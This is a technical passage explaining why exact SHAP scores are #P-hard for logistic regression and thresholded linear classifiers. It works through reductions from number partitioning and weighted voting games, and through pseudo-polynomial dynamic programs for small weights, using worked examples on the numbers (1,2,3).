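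The counting version, which is #P-hard, is to find how many subsets $S$ split the numbers into two groups with equal sums. The complement $\bar S$ of each such subset is counted too. For (1,2,3) the count is 2, from the subsets {3} and {1,2}. If the total is odd, the count is 0, so the proof covers only even totals $2c$, where each side of an equal split sums to $c$.

### Turning the numbers into a logistic model

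Van den Broeck and colleagues construct a logistic model whose average output under the uniform distribution contains this count. The model has one binary feature for each number, with $x_i=1$ meaning that $k_i$ belongs to the subset. Each of the $2^n$ inputs then describes one subset. The weights are

$$w_0=-\frac m2-mc,\qquad w_i=m\,k_i,$$

where $m$ is a whole number to choose later. If $s$ is the sum of the numbers in $S$, the log-odds for $S$ is

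$$w_0+\sum_{i\in S}w_i=m\left(s-c-\tfrac12\right).$$

Since $s$ and $c$ are whole numbers, the bracket is at most −1/2 when $s\le c$ and at least 1/2 when $s>c$. A large $m$ therefore pushes every probability close to 0 or 1.

We pair each subset with its complement, whose sum is $2c-s$. If the split is equal, both subsets have log-odds $-m/2$, so both probabilities are close to 0. If it is unequal, the subset with the larger sum has log-odds of at least $m/2$ and the other has at most $-3m/2$, so one probability is close to 1 and the other is close to 0. Each unequal pair therefore adds about 1 to the total, and each equal pair adds almost nothing.

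Without the term $-m/2$ in $w_0$, the two log-odds in every pair would be negatives of each other. Since $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$ for every $z$, the average output would then be exactly 1/2 whether or not the numbers could be split equally.

### Recovering the exact count

Let $P$ be the set of subsets that split the numbers equally. If the probabilities were exactly 0 or 1, the average output would be

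$$\mathbb{E}[F]=\frac12-\frac{|P|}{2^{n+1}},$$

and solving for $|P|$ would finish the proof. Because the logistic function only approaches 0 and 1, the actual proof has to bound the error. It sets $\varepsilon=1/2^{n+3}$ and chooses $m$ large enough that

$$2\sigma(-m/2)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad 1-\sigma(m/2)\le\varepsilon.$$

The probabilities in an equal pair then sum to between 0 and $\varepsilon$, and those in an unequal pair sum to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. Going through all $2^n$ subsets visits each pair twice, so the average output is the total of these pair sums divided by $2^{n+1}$. This gives

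$$\frac{(2^n-|P|)(1-\varepsilon)}{2^{n+1}}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[F]\;\le\;\frac{|P|\,\varepsilon+(2^n-|P|)(1+\varepsilon)}{2^{n+1}}.$$

Rearranging each side for $|P|$ yields

$$2^n-\frac{2^{n+1}\mathbb{E}[F]}{1-\varepsilon}\;\le\;|P|\;\le\;2^n(1+\varepsilon)-2^{n+1}\mathbb{E}[F].$$

The two bounds are less than 1 apart, so at most one whole number fits between them. Since $|P|$ is a whole number in that range, rounding up the lower bound gives it exactly:

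$$|P|=\left\lceil 2^n-\frac{2^{n+1}\mathbb{E}[F]}{1-\varepsilon}\right\rceil.$$

The construction takes polynomial time because $m$ only has to grow in proportion to $n$. Any whole number above about $1.39(n+4)$ works, so each weight $mk_i$ has only a few more digits than $k_i$. (The numbers $k_i$ themselves can be enormous, so the proof does not cover models with small whole-number weights.)

The outputs of the logistic function are generally irrational, so no program can write out the average in full, but a close enough approximation is sufficient. The inequalities place $2^n-2^{n+1}\mathbb{E}[F]$ within 1/8 of $|P|$, so rounding this expression to the nearest whole number gives $|P|$ even if the average is off by up to $1/2^{n+3}$. As with Boolean classifiers, the required precision grows with $n$.

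### The instance (1,2,3)

For the numbers (1,2,3), $n=3$, $c=3$ and $\varepsilon=1/64$. The smallest $m$ that meets both conditions is 10, which gives the model

$$F(x)=\sigma(-35+10x_1+20x_2+30x_3).$$

| Subset and complement | Sums | Log-odds | Sum of the two probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| {3} and {1,2} | 3 and 3 | −5 and −5 | 0.0134 |
| {2} and {1,3} | 2 and 4 | −15 and 5 | 0.9933 |
| {1} and {2,3} | 1 and 5 | −25 and 15 | 1.0000 |
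| none and {1,2,3} | 0 and 6 | −35 and 25 | 1.0000 |

The eight probabilities add up to about 3.0067, so the average output is about 0.3758. The lower bound is

$$8-\frac{16\times0.3758}{63/64}\approx1.89,$$

and rounding up gives 2, the correct number of equal splits. The upper bound is about 2.11, so no other whole number fits.

The numbers (1,1,4) have the same total but cannot be split equally. With the same $m$, the average output is about 0.4992 and the lower bound is about −0.11, which rounds up to 0.

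### From the average output to the SHAP scores

As with Boolean classifiers, the efficiency property means that subtracting the sum of the scores from the model's output gives the average output. The rounding formula then turns that average into the number of equal splits. A polynomial-time SHAP solver for logistic regression would therefore let us count equal splits in polynomial time, so computing the scores is at least as hard as counting equal splits.

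The model built from (1,2,3) outputs almost exactly 1 on the input (1,1,1). The three scores for this input are about 0.083, 0.085 and 0.456, which sum to 0.624. Subtracting this sum from 1 gives the model's average output, 0.376.

Because the proof uses the uniform distribution, the result covers both conditional and interventional SHAP, but not baseline SHAP.

### Probability, log-odds or odds

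Van den Broeck and colleagues define the model's output as a probability, so their theorem does not apply directly to a model that outputs a yes-or-no label. It does not apply at all to explanations of the log-odds, because the log-odds is a linear function of the features and its scores are $w_i(x_i-\mu_i)$.

The model built from (1,2,3) shows how much the choice of output matters. The input is again (1,1,1).

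| Feature | Weight | Log-odds score | Probability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 10 | 5 | 0.083 |
| x2 | 20 | 10 | 0.085 |
| x3 | 30 | 15 | 0.456 |
| Total | | 30 | 0.624 |

On the log-odds scale, x2 matters twice as much as x1. On the probability scale the two are almost equal.

The log-odds scores also carry no information about how many equal splits there are. In this construction the average log-odds is always $-m/2$, so it is −5 for both (1,2,3) and (1,1,4), even though their average probabilities differ. Passing a log-odds score through the logistic function does not give the probability score, because the probability score depends on how the feature interacts with the others.

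Switching to log-odds therefore gives a different explanation, not a faster way to compute the same one. Log-odds scores suit a data scientist who wants to check how a model weights its inputs. But a loan applicant who asks why their estimated risk of default is 12 percentage points above average needs scores that add up to 12 percentage points.

The odds, which are the probability of the positive class divided by that of the negative class, are also easy to explain exactly. They are a product with one factor per feature:

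$$\frac{F(x)}{1-F(x)}=e^{w_0}\prod_j e^{w_jx_j}.$$

Features do interact in a product, but Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, show how to avoid listing the coalitions. For baseline SHAP, let $u_j$ be the factor of feature $j$ at the explained input and $r_j$ its factor at the reference input. Then

$$\phi_i=e^{w_0}(u_i-r_i)\int_0^1\prod_{j\ne i}\bigl((1-t)\,r_j+t\,u_j\bigr)\,dt.$$

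Here $t$ is the probability that each of the other features belongs to the coalition, and averaging over $t$ reproduces the Shapley weights. The integrand is a polynomial of degree at most $n-1$, so a weighted sum of its values at about $n/2$ suitably chosen points gives the integral exactly.

For interventional SHAP with independent features, each feature's average factor replaces $r_j$. In the two-feature model $\sigma(-3+2x_1+2x_2)$, the average odds are $e^{-3}\bigl((1+e^2)/2\bigr)^2\approx0.876$. The odds at (1,1) are 2.718, so by symmetry each feature scores half the difference, 0.921.

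Mohammadi and colleagues tested the method on logistic models with 1,000 features. A median of 43 points was enough to guarantee an error of at most one in a million in every score, compared with 500 points for an exact result. On the odds scale, however, a few near-certain predictions can dominate the average, because raising a probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the odds from 99 to 999.

### What explanation software does by default

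The SHAP library usually explains logistic regression on the log-odds scale, where the scores are easy to compute. In SHAP's *Sentiment Analysis with Logistic Regression*, a tutorial on classifying film reviews, the user passes a fitted model to the library's general explainer and gets scores in log-odds. The documentation for SHAP's LinearExplainer gives the closed formula for independent features. To account for correlations, LinearExplainer has to estimate a transformation by sampling.

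Other tools in the library have different defaults. According to the SHAP documentation, KernelExplainer works with any function the user supplies and keeps that function's units by default, so a user who supplies the function that returns probabilities gets estimated probability scores. TreeExplainer's default depends on the tree model. The documentation lists log-odds for binary classifiers from XGBoost, a popular program for training tree ensembles, but probabilities for scikit-learn's random forest classifiers. Two analysts can therefore explain the same logistic model with the same library and rank its features differently.

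KernelExplainer's "logit" option averages the probabilities first and then converts each average to log-odds, so it does not compute the easy log-odds scores. For the model built from (1,2,3), the scores of the input (1,1,1) would sum to about 25.5 rather than 30. Computing these scores exactly under the uniform distribution is also #P-hard. Their sum is the log-odds of the output minus the log-odds of the average probability, so anyone who has the scores can recover the average probability and count the equal splits.

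KernelExplainer averages the model's output over a background dataset. This average is easy to compute, so the reduction from number partitioning does not show that this version of the problem is hard.

### Naive Bayes classifiers and logistic circuits

The theorem extends to other models that output probabilities, such as naive Bayes classifiers. A naive Bayes classifier estimates how common each class is and how often each feature value occurs within each class, then combines these estimates with Bayes' rule, treating the features as independent within each class. Its output's log-odds equal the log-odds of the class frequencies plus one term for each feature, so with binary features the classifier is a logistic regression model.

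The hardness proof also needs a translation in the other direction. Given logistic weights, let feature $i$ equal 1 with probability $\sigma(w_i/2)$ in the positive class and $\sigma(-w_i/2)$ in the negative class, and let the log-odds of the class frequencies be $w_0+\sum_i w_i/2$. The resulting classifier gives the same probability as the logistic model on every input. For the model built from (1,2,3), $x_1$ equals 1 with probability 0.993 in the positive class and 0.007 in the negative class.

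This translation keeps the description short only if the classifier stores logarithms of its probabilities. If $k_i$ is 1,000,000 and $m$ is 10, one of the probabilities is about $e^{-5{,}000{,}000}$, which has more than two million zeros after the decimal point. Number partitioning is hard only when the numbers can be very large, so the reduction does not directly apply to naive Bayes classifiers whose probabilities are written as ordinary fractions.

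The feature distribution matters too. The corollary assumes that the features are independent overall, but a naive Bayes classifier assumes independence only within each class. If inputs came from the classifier's own distribution, its average output would be the frequency of the positive class. In the (1,2,3) example, that is about 0.007, compared with 0.376 under the uniform distribution. This frequency can't be used to tell whether the numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

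A logistic circuit adds up the weights on the parts of a Boolean circuit that an input activates and applies the logistic function to the total. Logistic regression is a special case, so Van den Broeck and colleagues list logistic circuits as hard, along with neural networks that use the logistic function in their neurons. They list regression circuits as easy, because these generalize linear regression in a similar way but don't apply the logistic function to the total.

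## What changes when a linear classifier outputs a yes-or-no label?

A bank that uses logistic regression may report only whether it approves a loan, not the probability it computed. Explaining that label means computing SHAP scores for a model whose output is always 0 or 1. These scores are still #P-hard to compute. The proof is shorter than the one for probabilities because there is no rounding error to bound.

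### From a probability to a label

The logistic function is at least 1/2 exactly when its argument is at least 0. A logistic model that answers "yes" at probability 1/2 or above therefore only checks the sign of its log-odds. Writing $\theta=-w_0$, its label is

$$f(x)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\sum_i w_ix_i\ge\theta,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A linear classifier that outputs a yes-or-no label is called a thresholded linear classifier, or perceptron. A stricter cut-off, such as probability 0.9, only changes the threshold $\theta$. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) note that developers usually train neural classifiers with a logistic output, but that the trained classifier's decisions depend only on the log-odds. They therefore analyse trained models with a step function at the output.

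The logistic model built from the numbers (1,2,3) has log-odds $-35+10x_1+20x_2+30x_3$, which are nonnegative when $x_1+2x_2+3x_3\ge3.5$. This sum is always a whole number, so the label is 1 when the sum is at least 4, which gives a classifier with weights (1,2,3) and threshold 4.

### Counting equal splits without rounding

Each input again represents a subset of the numbers. Three of the eight subsets reach the threshold: {1,3}, {2,3} and {1,2,3}. The average output under the uniform distribution is exactly 3/8, compared with about 0.3758 for the logistic model.

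Suppose the numbers $k_1,\dots,k_n$ add up to $2c$, and let $A$ be the number of subsets with a sum of at least $c+1$. Their complements are the $A$ subsets with a sum below $c$. The remaining subsets sum to exactly $c$ and are the equal splits, so their number is

$$|P|=2^n-2A.$$

For (1,2,3) this gives 8 − 2·3 = 2, from {3} and {1,2}.

As with other Boolean classifiers, the SHAP scores determine $A$, the number of accepted inputs. For the input (1,1,1) under the uniform distribution, the scores are 1/12, 1/12 and 11/24. They add up to 5/8, so $A$ is 8 (1 − 5/8) = 3. A polynomial-time SHAP solver for thresholded linear classifiers would therefore let us count equal splits in polynomial time.

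Barceló and colleagues use a slightly different argument, which works for any target sum $t$, to prove that counting accepted inputs is #P-complete. The number of subsets that sum to exactly $t$ is the number that sum to at least $t$ minus the number that sum to at least $t+1$. With the weights (1,2,3), three subsets sum to at least 4 and two sum to at least 5, so exactly one sums to 4. Counting the inputs accepted by two classifiers that differ only in their thresholds therefore solves the counting version of the subset-sum problem, which is #P-complete.

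The same counting problem appears when the players are training examples rather than features. *Exact and Certified Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Regression* (2026) studies how much each training point contributes to a model that predicts from the nearest examples. When the model outputs a class label, computing a point's Shapley value is #P-hard if the weights are written in binary.

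### Other explanations of the same label are easy

Like the logistic function, a threshold makes the features interact. In the classifier with weights (1,2,3), switching on $x_1$ changes the label only if $x_3$ is on and $x_2$ is off. *Additive Models Explained* proves that computing SHAP scores for the label is also #P-hard when a separate function first transforms each feature, even where computing the scores for the sum takes polynomial time.

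A similar gap exists for ensembles of decision trees. Marzouk and colleagues show that interventional scores take polynomial time to compute when the ensemble outputs a number, but are #P-hard when it outputs a class, even with independent features. A tree that tests one binary feature can represent one weighted term in a linear classifier, so thresholded linear classifiers are a special case of weighted votes among such trees.

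Some explanations are still easy to compute with a threshold. Barceló and colleagues study one such explanation, the smallest number of features that must change to flip the label. For a thresholded linear classifier, one can find this number by sorting the features by how far changing each one moves the sum towards the other side of the threshold, then changing them in that order, largest first, until the label flips. In the example, the input (1,1,1) has a sum of 6, and switching off $x_3$ lowers it to 3, so one change is enough.

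Sorting also finds a smallest set of features that guarantees the label whatever values the other features take. For (1,1,1), fixing $x_2$ and $x_3$ guarantees a sum of at least 5, and no single feature is enough. The reverse holds for decision trees, where counting accepted inputs is easy but deciding whether a guaranteeing set of a given size exists is NP-complete. Computing SHAP values for thresholded linear classifiers is hard because it requires averaging over all inputs, so this hardness does not extend to every kind of explanation.

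### Baseline SHAP as voting power

The argument based on accepted inputs does not apply to baseline SHAP, because baseline SHAP scores sum to the difference between two known outputs. The proof that baseline SHAP is hard to compute for linear classifiers relies on an older problem about voting.

*The Complexity of Power-Index Comparison* (Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra, 2008) defines a weighted voting game by a nonnegative whole-number weight for each player and a quota $q$. A coalition wins if its total weight is at least $q$. Shareholder votes work this way, with shares as weights. A player's weight can be a poor guide to their influence. With weights 8, 7 and 2 and a quota of 9, any two players win and no single player does, so all three have the same power.

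Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a measure of this power in 1954. The players join a coalition one at a time in random order, and the player whose arrival turns it from losing to winning is the pivot. A player's Shapley-Shubik index is the fraction of the $n!$ orders in which that player is the pivot.

This index is exactly baseline SHAP for a thresholded linear classifier with nonnegative weights, when the explained input is all ones and the reference is all zeros. The features in a coalition $S$ then have the value 1 and all others have the value 0, so

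$$v(S)=f(x_S;r_{\bar S})=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\sum_{i\in S}w_i\ge\theta,\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With quota $q=\theta$, $v$ is the payoff function of the voting game. SHAP averages the change $v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ over all orders of the features, where $S$ is the set of features that come before $i$. Because the weights are nonnegative, the change is 1 when feature $i$ is the pivot and 0 otherwise, so the average is the fraction of orders in which $i$ is the pivot.

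The match with a weighted voting game extends to other inputs and references. Changing feature $i$ from its reference value to its value in the explained input adds $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ to the sum. If none of these amounts is negative, they act as the voters' weights, and the quota is the threshold minus the reference's sum.

### The six orders

For weights (1,2,3) and quota 4, the index takes six lines to compute.

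| Order of arrival | Running total | Pivot |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, **6** | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1, **4**, 6 | 3 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, **6** | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2, **5**, 6 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 3, **4**, 6 | 1 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 3, **5**, 6 | 2 |

The indices are 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6 for the features with weights 1, 2 and 3. The first two are equal because each feature can help reach the threshold only in combination with the third, and either is enough. A user who treats the classifier's weights as measures of importance would rank the second feature above the first, although swapping their values never changes the label.

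In larger games, the indices can follow the weights quite closely. Matsui and Matsui's *A Survey of Algorithms for Calculating Power Indices of Weighted Majority Games* reports indices for the United States Electoral College, treating each state's electors as a bloc. The largest state had 54 of the 538 votes (10.0%) and an index of 10.8%. The smallest states each had 3 votes (0.56%) and an index of 0.54%.

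### One voter's power can encode a count

Deng and Papadimitriou (1994), in *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, prove that computing the Shapley value in weighted majority games is #P-complete. Most of their paper concerns a different game, in which the players are nodes of a graph and a coalition earns the total weight of the edges between its members. The Shapley value is easy to compute in that game, because each player gets half the total weight of the edges that touch it. They use the weighted majority game as an example of how much the complexity can change when the payoff is defined differently.

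Their proof starts from numbers $a_1,\dots,a_m$ with total $M$ and asks how many subsets sum to exactly $M/2$. It uses instances in which all such subsets have the same size $k$, a restriction that keeps the counting problem #P-complete. The numbers become voters' weights, and one more voter joins with weight 1. The quota is $M/2+1$, a bare majority of the new total. The extra voter is then the pivot only when the voters before it have a total of exactly $M/2$. Each solution accounts for $k!\,(m-k)!$ of the $(m+1)!$ orders, so the extra voter's index is

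$$\frac{k!\,(m-k)!}{(m+1)!}\times(\text{number of solutions}).$$

The numbers (1,2,3,4) sum to 10, and two subsets, each with two members, sum to 5: {1,4} and {2,3}. The extra voter joins a game with quota 6, and each solution contributes 2!·2!/5! = 1/30 to its index, so the index is 1/15. Multiplying the index by 30 gives the number of solutions, 2. If solutions had different sizes, their contributions could differ, and one index might not determine the number of solutions.

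This reduction needs the score of only one feature, whereas the reduction through the efficiency property needs all $n$.

### How directly the index gives the count

An index is a fraction, but multiplying it by $n!$ gives a whole number, which counts the orders in which the player is the pivot. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra call this the raw index. The raw index belongs to #P, which is why this problem can be #P-complete, while SHAP computation in general is only #P-hard.

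Reductions that call the solver once can be divided into three kinds. In a metric reduction, the program that converts the solver's answer into the desired count may also use the original problem. In a many-one reduction, it uses only the answer. In a parsimonious reduction, the solver's answer is the desired count, so no conversion is needed.

The extra voter in the (1,2,3,4) example has a raw index of 120/15 = 8. Dividing by 2!·2! = 4 gives 2, the number of solutions, but a program cannot work out the divisor from the number 8 alone. Deng and Papadimitriou's proof gives a metric reduction. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra strengthen it to a many-one reduction by restricting the instances to sizes so far apart that their possible nonzero answers never overlap. The size of a nonzero answer then determines the divisor.

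They also prove that no parsimonious reduction can work for every problem in #P. With four or more players, each winning change contributes $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ orders to the raw index. This number is always even, so the raw index is even too. With three or fewer players, the raw index is at most 3! = 6. No player can therefore have a raw index of 7, although an instance of a problem in #P can have seven solutions.

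This distinction matters for comparisons but not for whether SHAP is #P-hard, since any of the three reductions would be enough to show that. Faliszewski and Hemaspaandra prove that deciding in which of two games a given player has the higher index is complete for PP, the class of yes-or-no problems where the answer is yes exactly when more than half of all possible certificates are valid. An auditor faces this problem when checking whether retraining a linear classifier raised one feature's baseline score. PP contains NP, and a polynomial-time solver for a PP-complete problem would make every #P counting problem solvable in polynomial time.

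Comparing players within one game is much easier, because a player with a larger weight never has a smaller index. Sorting the features by weight therefore ranks their baseline scores correctly, apart from ties. Matsui and Matsui prove that deciding whether the two heaviest players have different indices is NP-complete, so detecting ties is hard.

The proof gives the two heaviest players weights $M+1$ and $M$, and adds the numbers of a partitioning problem with total $M$ as the other voters' weights. The quota is a bare majority. The two heaviest players have different power indices only if some subset of the numbers sums to $M/2$. For example, the players with weights 7 and 6 have different indices when the numbers are (1,2,3), but identical indices when they are (1,1,4), which have the same total but can't be split equally.

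### Features that never matter

A dummy is a voter who is never decisive. A voter with positive weight can still be a dummy. In an example from Matsui and Matsui, voters with weights 10, 10 and 1 face a quota of 11. Any two of them win, so each has an index of 1/3. If another voter with weight 10 joins and the quota rises to 16, a coalition wins exactly when it includes at least two of the voters with weight 10, so the voter with weight 1 is a dummy.

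Matsui and Matsui prove that deciding whether a voter is not a dummy is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because it is easy to check that a given coalition loses without the voter and wins with them. To show hardness, they again add a voter with weight 1 to a number-partitioning instance and set the quota just above half the total. For (1,2,3) the quota is 4, and the new voter is decisive when joining {3} or {1,2}, which gives an index of 1/6. For (1,1,4) the quota is also 4, but the voter with weight 4 always decides the outcome alone, so the new voter is a dummy. Deciding whether a voter is a dummy is therefore coNP-complete.

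For a classifier with binary features, a dummy is a feature that never affects the label. *Additive Models Explained* calls such a feature redundant and proves that detecting one is coNP-complete for a wider class of additive classifiers with discrete inputs.

A dummy feature, one that never affects the label, has a baseline score of 0. Every other feature has a positive score when the explained input is all ones and the reference is all zeros. Deciding whether a score is exactly 0 therefore amounts to deciding whether the feature is a dummy, which is coNP-complete. The same holds for SHAP under the uniform distribution if the weights are nonnegative and the input is all ones. In that case, revealing that a feature is 1 never lowers the expected output, and revealing it first raises the expected output if the feature affects the label on at least one input. So even testing whether a score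 is zero is intractable for both versions of SHAP unless P equals NP.

### Which proof covers which version of SHAP

The two #P-hardness proofs apply to different value functions. The subset-counting proof covers conditional and interventional SHAP under the uniform distribution, and therefore under the class of all product distributions. It works for any input being explained. The voting proof covers baseline SHAP with an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference. Both proofs must allow weights with many digits, because dynamic programming solves these problems when the weights are small.

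The voting proof shows that interventional SHAP scores are hard to compute for the class of all product distributions. A distribution that always returns the all-zeros input is a product distribution, and interventional SHAP under it equals baseline SHAP. The proof does not establish whether the scores are hard to compute under the uniform distribution, but subset counting settles that case.

For the classifier with weights (1,2,3) and threshold 4, the scores of the input (1,1,1) are:

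| Feature | Probability, uniform inputs | Label, uniform inputs | Label, baseline (0,0,0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.083 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| x2 | 0.085 | 1/12 ≈ 0.083 | 1/6 ≈ 0.167 |
| x3 | 0.456 | 11/24 ≈ 0.458 | 4/6 ≈ 0.667 |
| Total | 0.624 | 5/8 = 0.625 | 1 |

The first column comes from the logistic model before thresholding. Its scores are close to those of the label because the construction pushes nearly every probability towards 0 or 1. In a model with moderate probabilities, the two sets of scores could differ widely.

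As in the OR example, each uniform score is the average of the baseline scores over all reference inputs. The baseline score of x3 is 2/3 for the reference (0,0,0). It is 1 for each of the other three references with x3 = 0, because x3 is then the only feature needed, and 0 for the four references with x3 = 1. The average is (2/3 + 3)/8 = 11/24. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ references, so averaging baseline scores one at a time does not give a polynomial-time reduction from the uniform version to the baseline version.

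## Does the hardness of linear classifiers depend on very large weights?

Yes, for a linear classifier on binary features, exact SHAP scores are hard to compute only if the weights need many digits. If the weights are small whole numbers, an algorithm can use a table of partial sums to compute the scores in polynomial time, whether the classifier outputs yes-or-no labels or logistic probabilities. The hardness proofs for these models turn the numbers in a partitioning problem into weights, and that problem is easy when the numbers are small.

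### Number partitioning with small numbers

A set of 100 whole numbers has $2^{100}$ subsets, but if no number exceeds 1,000, every subset sum lies between 0 and 100,000, so many subsets have the same sum. A program can take the numbers one at a time and record how many subsets so far have each possible sum. This takes about ten million updates. After the last number, the entry for half the total is the number of equal splits.

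The method fails for long numbers. If the 100 numbers have 30 decimal digits each, there are up to $10^{32}$ possible sums, more than there are subsets.

This running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it is polynomial in the values of the numbers but exponential in how many digits they have. Each extra decimal digit makes the table ten times as wide. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) equivalently describes such an algorithm as one that runs in polynomial time when the input numbers are written in unary, with 5 as five marks.

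Number partitioning is therefore NP-complete only if the numbers can gain digits as the set grows. The same condition applies to the SHAP proofs, because they use these numbers, or modest multiples of them, as weights.

### Counting coalitions by size and total weight

The Shapley formula weights a coalition by its size, so the table for SHAP needs a row for each size as well as a column for each sum. Let $c(k,y)$ be the number of coalitions with $k$ features and total weight $y$. At the start, only the empty coalition exists, so $c(0,0)=1$ and all other entries are 0. Adding a feature with weight $w_j$ updates every entry:

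$$c(k,y)\leftarrow c(k,y)+c(k-1,\,y-w_j).$$

The first term counts the coalitions without the new feature and the second counts those with it. For the weights (1,2,3), the finished table is:

| Size | Sum 0 | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 | Sum 4 | Sum 5 | Sum 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

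This method comes from research on voting power and is older than SHAP by decades. Kakimura and Terai (2025), in *Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, credit Cantor with writing the same counts as the coefficients of a polynomial, which for these weights is

$$(1+yx)(1+yx^2)(1+yx^3)=1+y(x+x^2+x^3)+y^2(x^3+x^4+x^5)+y^3x^6.$$

Here the exponent of $y$ is the size of the coalition and the exponent of $x$ is its total weight. Mann and Shapley used this representation in a 1962 report on voting power in the US Electoral College.

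Because baseline SHAP with an all-ones input and an all-zeros reference is the Shapley-Shubik index, the table also gives baseline scores. Feature $i$ changes the label when the other features in the coalition fall short of the threshold $q$ by at most $w_i$. If $c_i(k,y)$ counts only coalitions without feature $i$, Matsui and Matsui obtain its score as

$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\sum_{y=q-w_i}^{q-1}c_i(k,y).$$

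With threshold 4, adding the feature with weight 3 to a coalition of the other features changes the output when the coalition's weights sum to 1, 2 or 3. Two coalitions of size 1 and one of size 2 meet this condition, so the score is 2·(1/6) + 1/3 = 2/3, the same as in the list of six orders.

For other inputs and references, the amounts $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ again act as the weights. If some amounts are negative, the table needs columns for negative sums, and a feature can also switch the label from 1 to 0.

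### How long the table takes to fill

Let $W$ be the sum of the weights' absolute values. Each of the $n$ features requires updates to at most about $n$ rows and $W$ columns, so filling the table takes at most about $n^2W$ updates. With 100 features and whole-number weights up to 1,000 in absolute value, $W$ is at most 100,000, which gives at most about $10^9$ updates, compared with about $10^{30}$ coalitions.

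Building a separate table for each feature would multiply the cost by $n$. Uno (2003), in *Efficient Computation of Power Indices for Weighted Majority Games*, avoids this by reusing partial tables, which reduces the time for all players from order $n^3q$ to order $n^2q$. It is also possible to build one table with every feature in it and take each feature out by running the update backwards:

$$c_i(k,y)=c(k,y)-c_i(k-1,\,y-w_i).$$

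In the example, removing the feature with weight 1 leaves the empty coalition, two coalitions of size 1 with sums 2 and 3, and one of size 2 with sum 5. Only the coalition with sum 3 is exactly 1 short of the threshold, so the score is 1/6.

Kakimura and Terai use fast polynomial multiplication to further reduce the time for all players to order $nq\log q$. Like most authors in this area, they treat each arithmetic operation on $n$-bit numbers as a single step. The counts can be nearly as large as $2^n$, so the actual running time can be up to $n$ times longer, but with 100 features each count fits into two 64-bit machine words.

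The Electoral College example has 51 players and a quota of 270, so filling the table for one state takes about 700,000 updates. Matsui and Matsui report that a program of this kind computed all the power indices in a few minutes on a late-1990s workstation.

### From counts to probabilities

Under a product distribution, the table can hold probabilities instead of counts. Let feature $j$ equal 1 with probability $p_j$, and let $P(y)$ be the probability that the features processed so far add up to $y$. Adding feature $j$ gives

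$$P(y)\leftarrow(1-p_j)\,P(y)+p_j\,P(y-w_j).$$

The average output doesn't depend on coalition sizes, so computing it takes only about $nW$ updates. For the weights (1,2,3) and uniform inputs, the sum 3 has probability 2/8 and each of the other six sums has probability 1/8. With threshold 4, the average label is the probability that the sum is 4, 5 or 6, which is 3/8.

Van den Broeck and colleagues recover SHAP scores from a model's average outputs under slightly changed product distributions. The table gives each of those averages, so computing the scores also takes pseudo-polynomial time. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for thresholded linear classifiers, using a dynamic program that computes the coalition values directly.

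A simpler version of the direct method follows from the voting table. To score feature $i$, leave it out and let $T(k,y)$ be the probability that the weighted sum of the other features is $y$, added up over all coalitions of size $k$. A feature in the coalition has its known value $x_j$, and a feature outside it is random, so the update has three terms:

$$T(k,y)\leftarrow T(k-1,\,y-w_jx_j)+(1-p_j)\,T(k,y)+p_j\,T(k,\,y-w_j).$$

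For the input (1,1,1) and the feature with weight 3, the other two features give this table:

| Coalition size | Sum 0 | Sum 1 | Sum 2 | Sum 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the third feature is known to be 1, the label is 1 whenever the others add up to at least 1. If it is unknown, it equals 1 half the time, and the label can be 1 only then because the others cannot reach 4 alone. Revealing it therefore adds half of each entry in the last three columns, which is 3/8 for size 0, 1 for size 1 and 1/2 for size 2. Multiplying these by the Shapley weights 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3 and summing gives 1/8 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 11/24, the score found earlier.

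### Logistic output

The table doesn't depend on what the model does with the weighted sum. The theorem of Bassan and colleagues concerns labels, but the extension to logistic probabilities is a short derivation. Inputs with the same weighted sum have the same probability, so the average output needs one evaluation of the logistic function for each distinct sum:

$$\mathbb{E}[F]=\sum_y P(y)\,\sigma(w_0+my),$$

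where the model's weights are $m$ times whole numbers and $y$ is the sum of those whole numbers. The model built from (1,2,3) has $w_0=-35$ and $m=10$. Its seven distinct sums give

$$\tfrac18\bigl[\sigma(-35)+\sigma(-25)+\sigma(-15)+2\sigma(-5)+\sigma(5)+\sigma(15)+\sigma(25)\bigr]\approx0.3758,$$

which matches the average over all eight inputs. With 100 features and whole numbers up to 1,000, at most 100,001 evaluations replace $2^{100}$. Using $\sigma$ in place of the threshold test in the table $T$ gives the SHAP scores too.

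The number of columns depends on how many steps of a common size the weights span, not on the factor $m$. A model with weights 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 therefore needs the same table as one with weights 10, 20 and 30.

### Weights stored in 8 bits and as floating-point numbers

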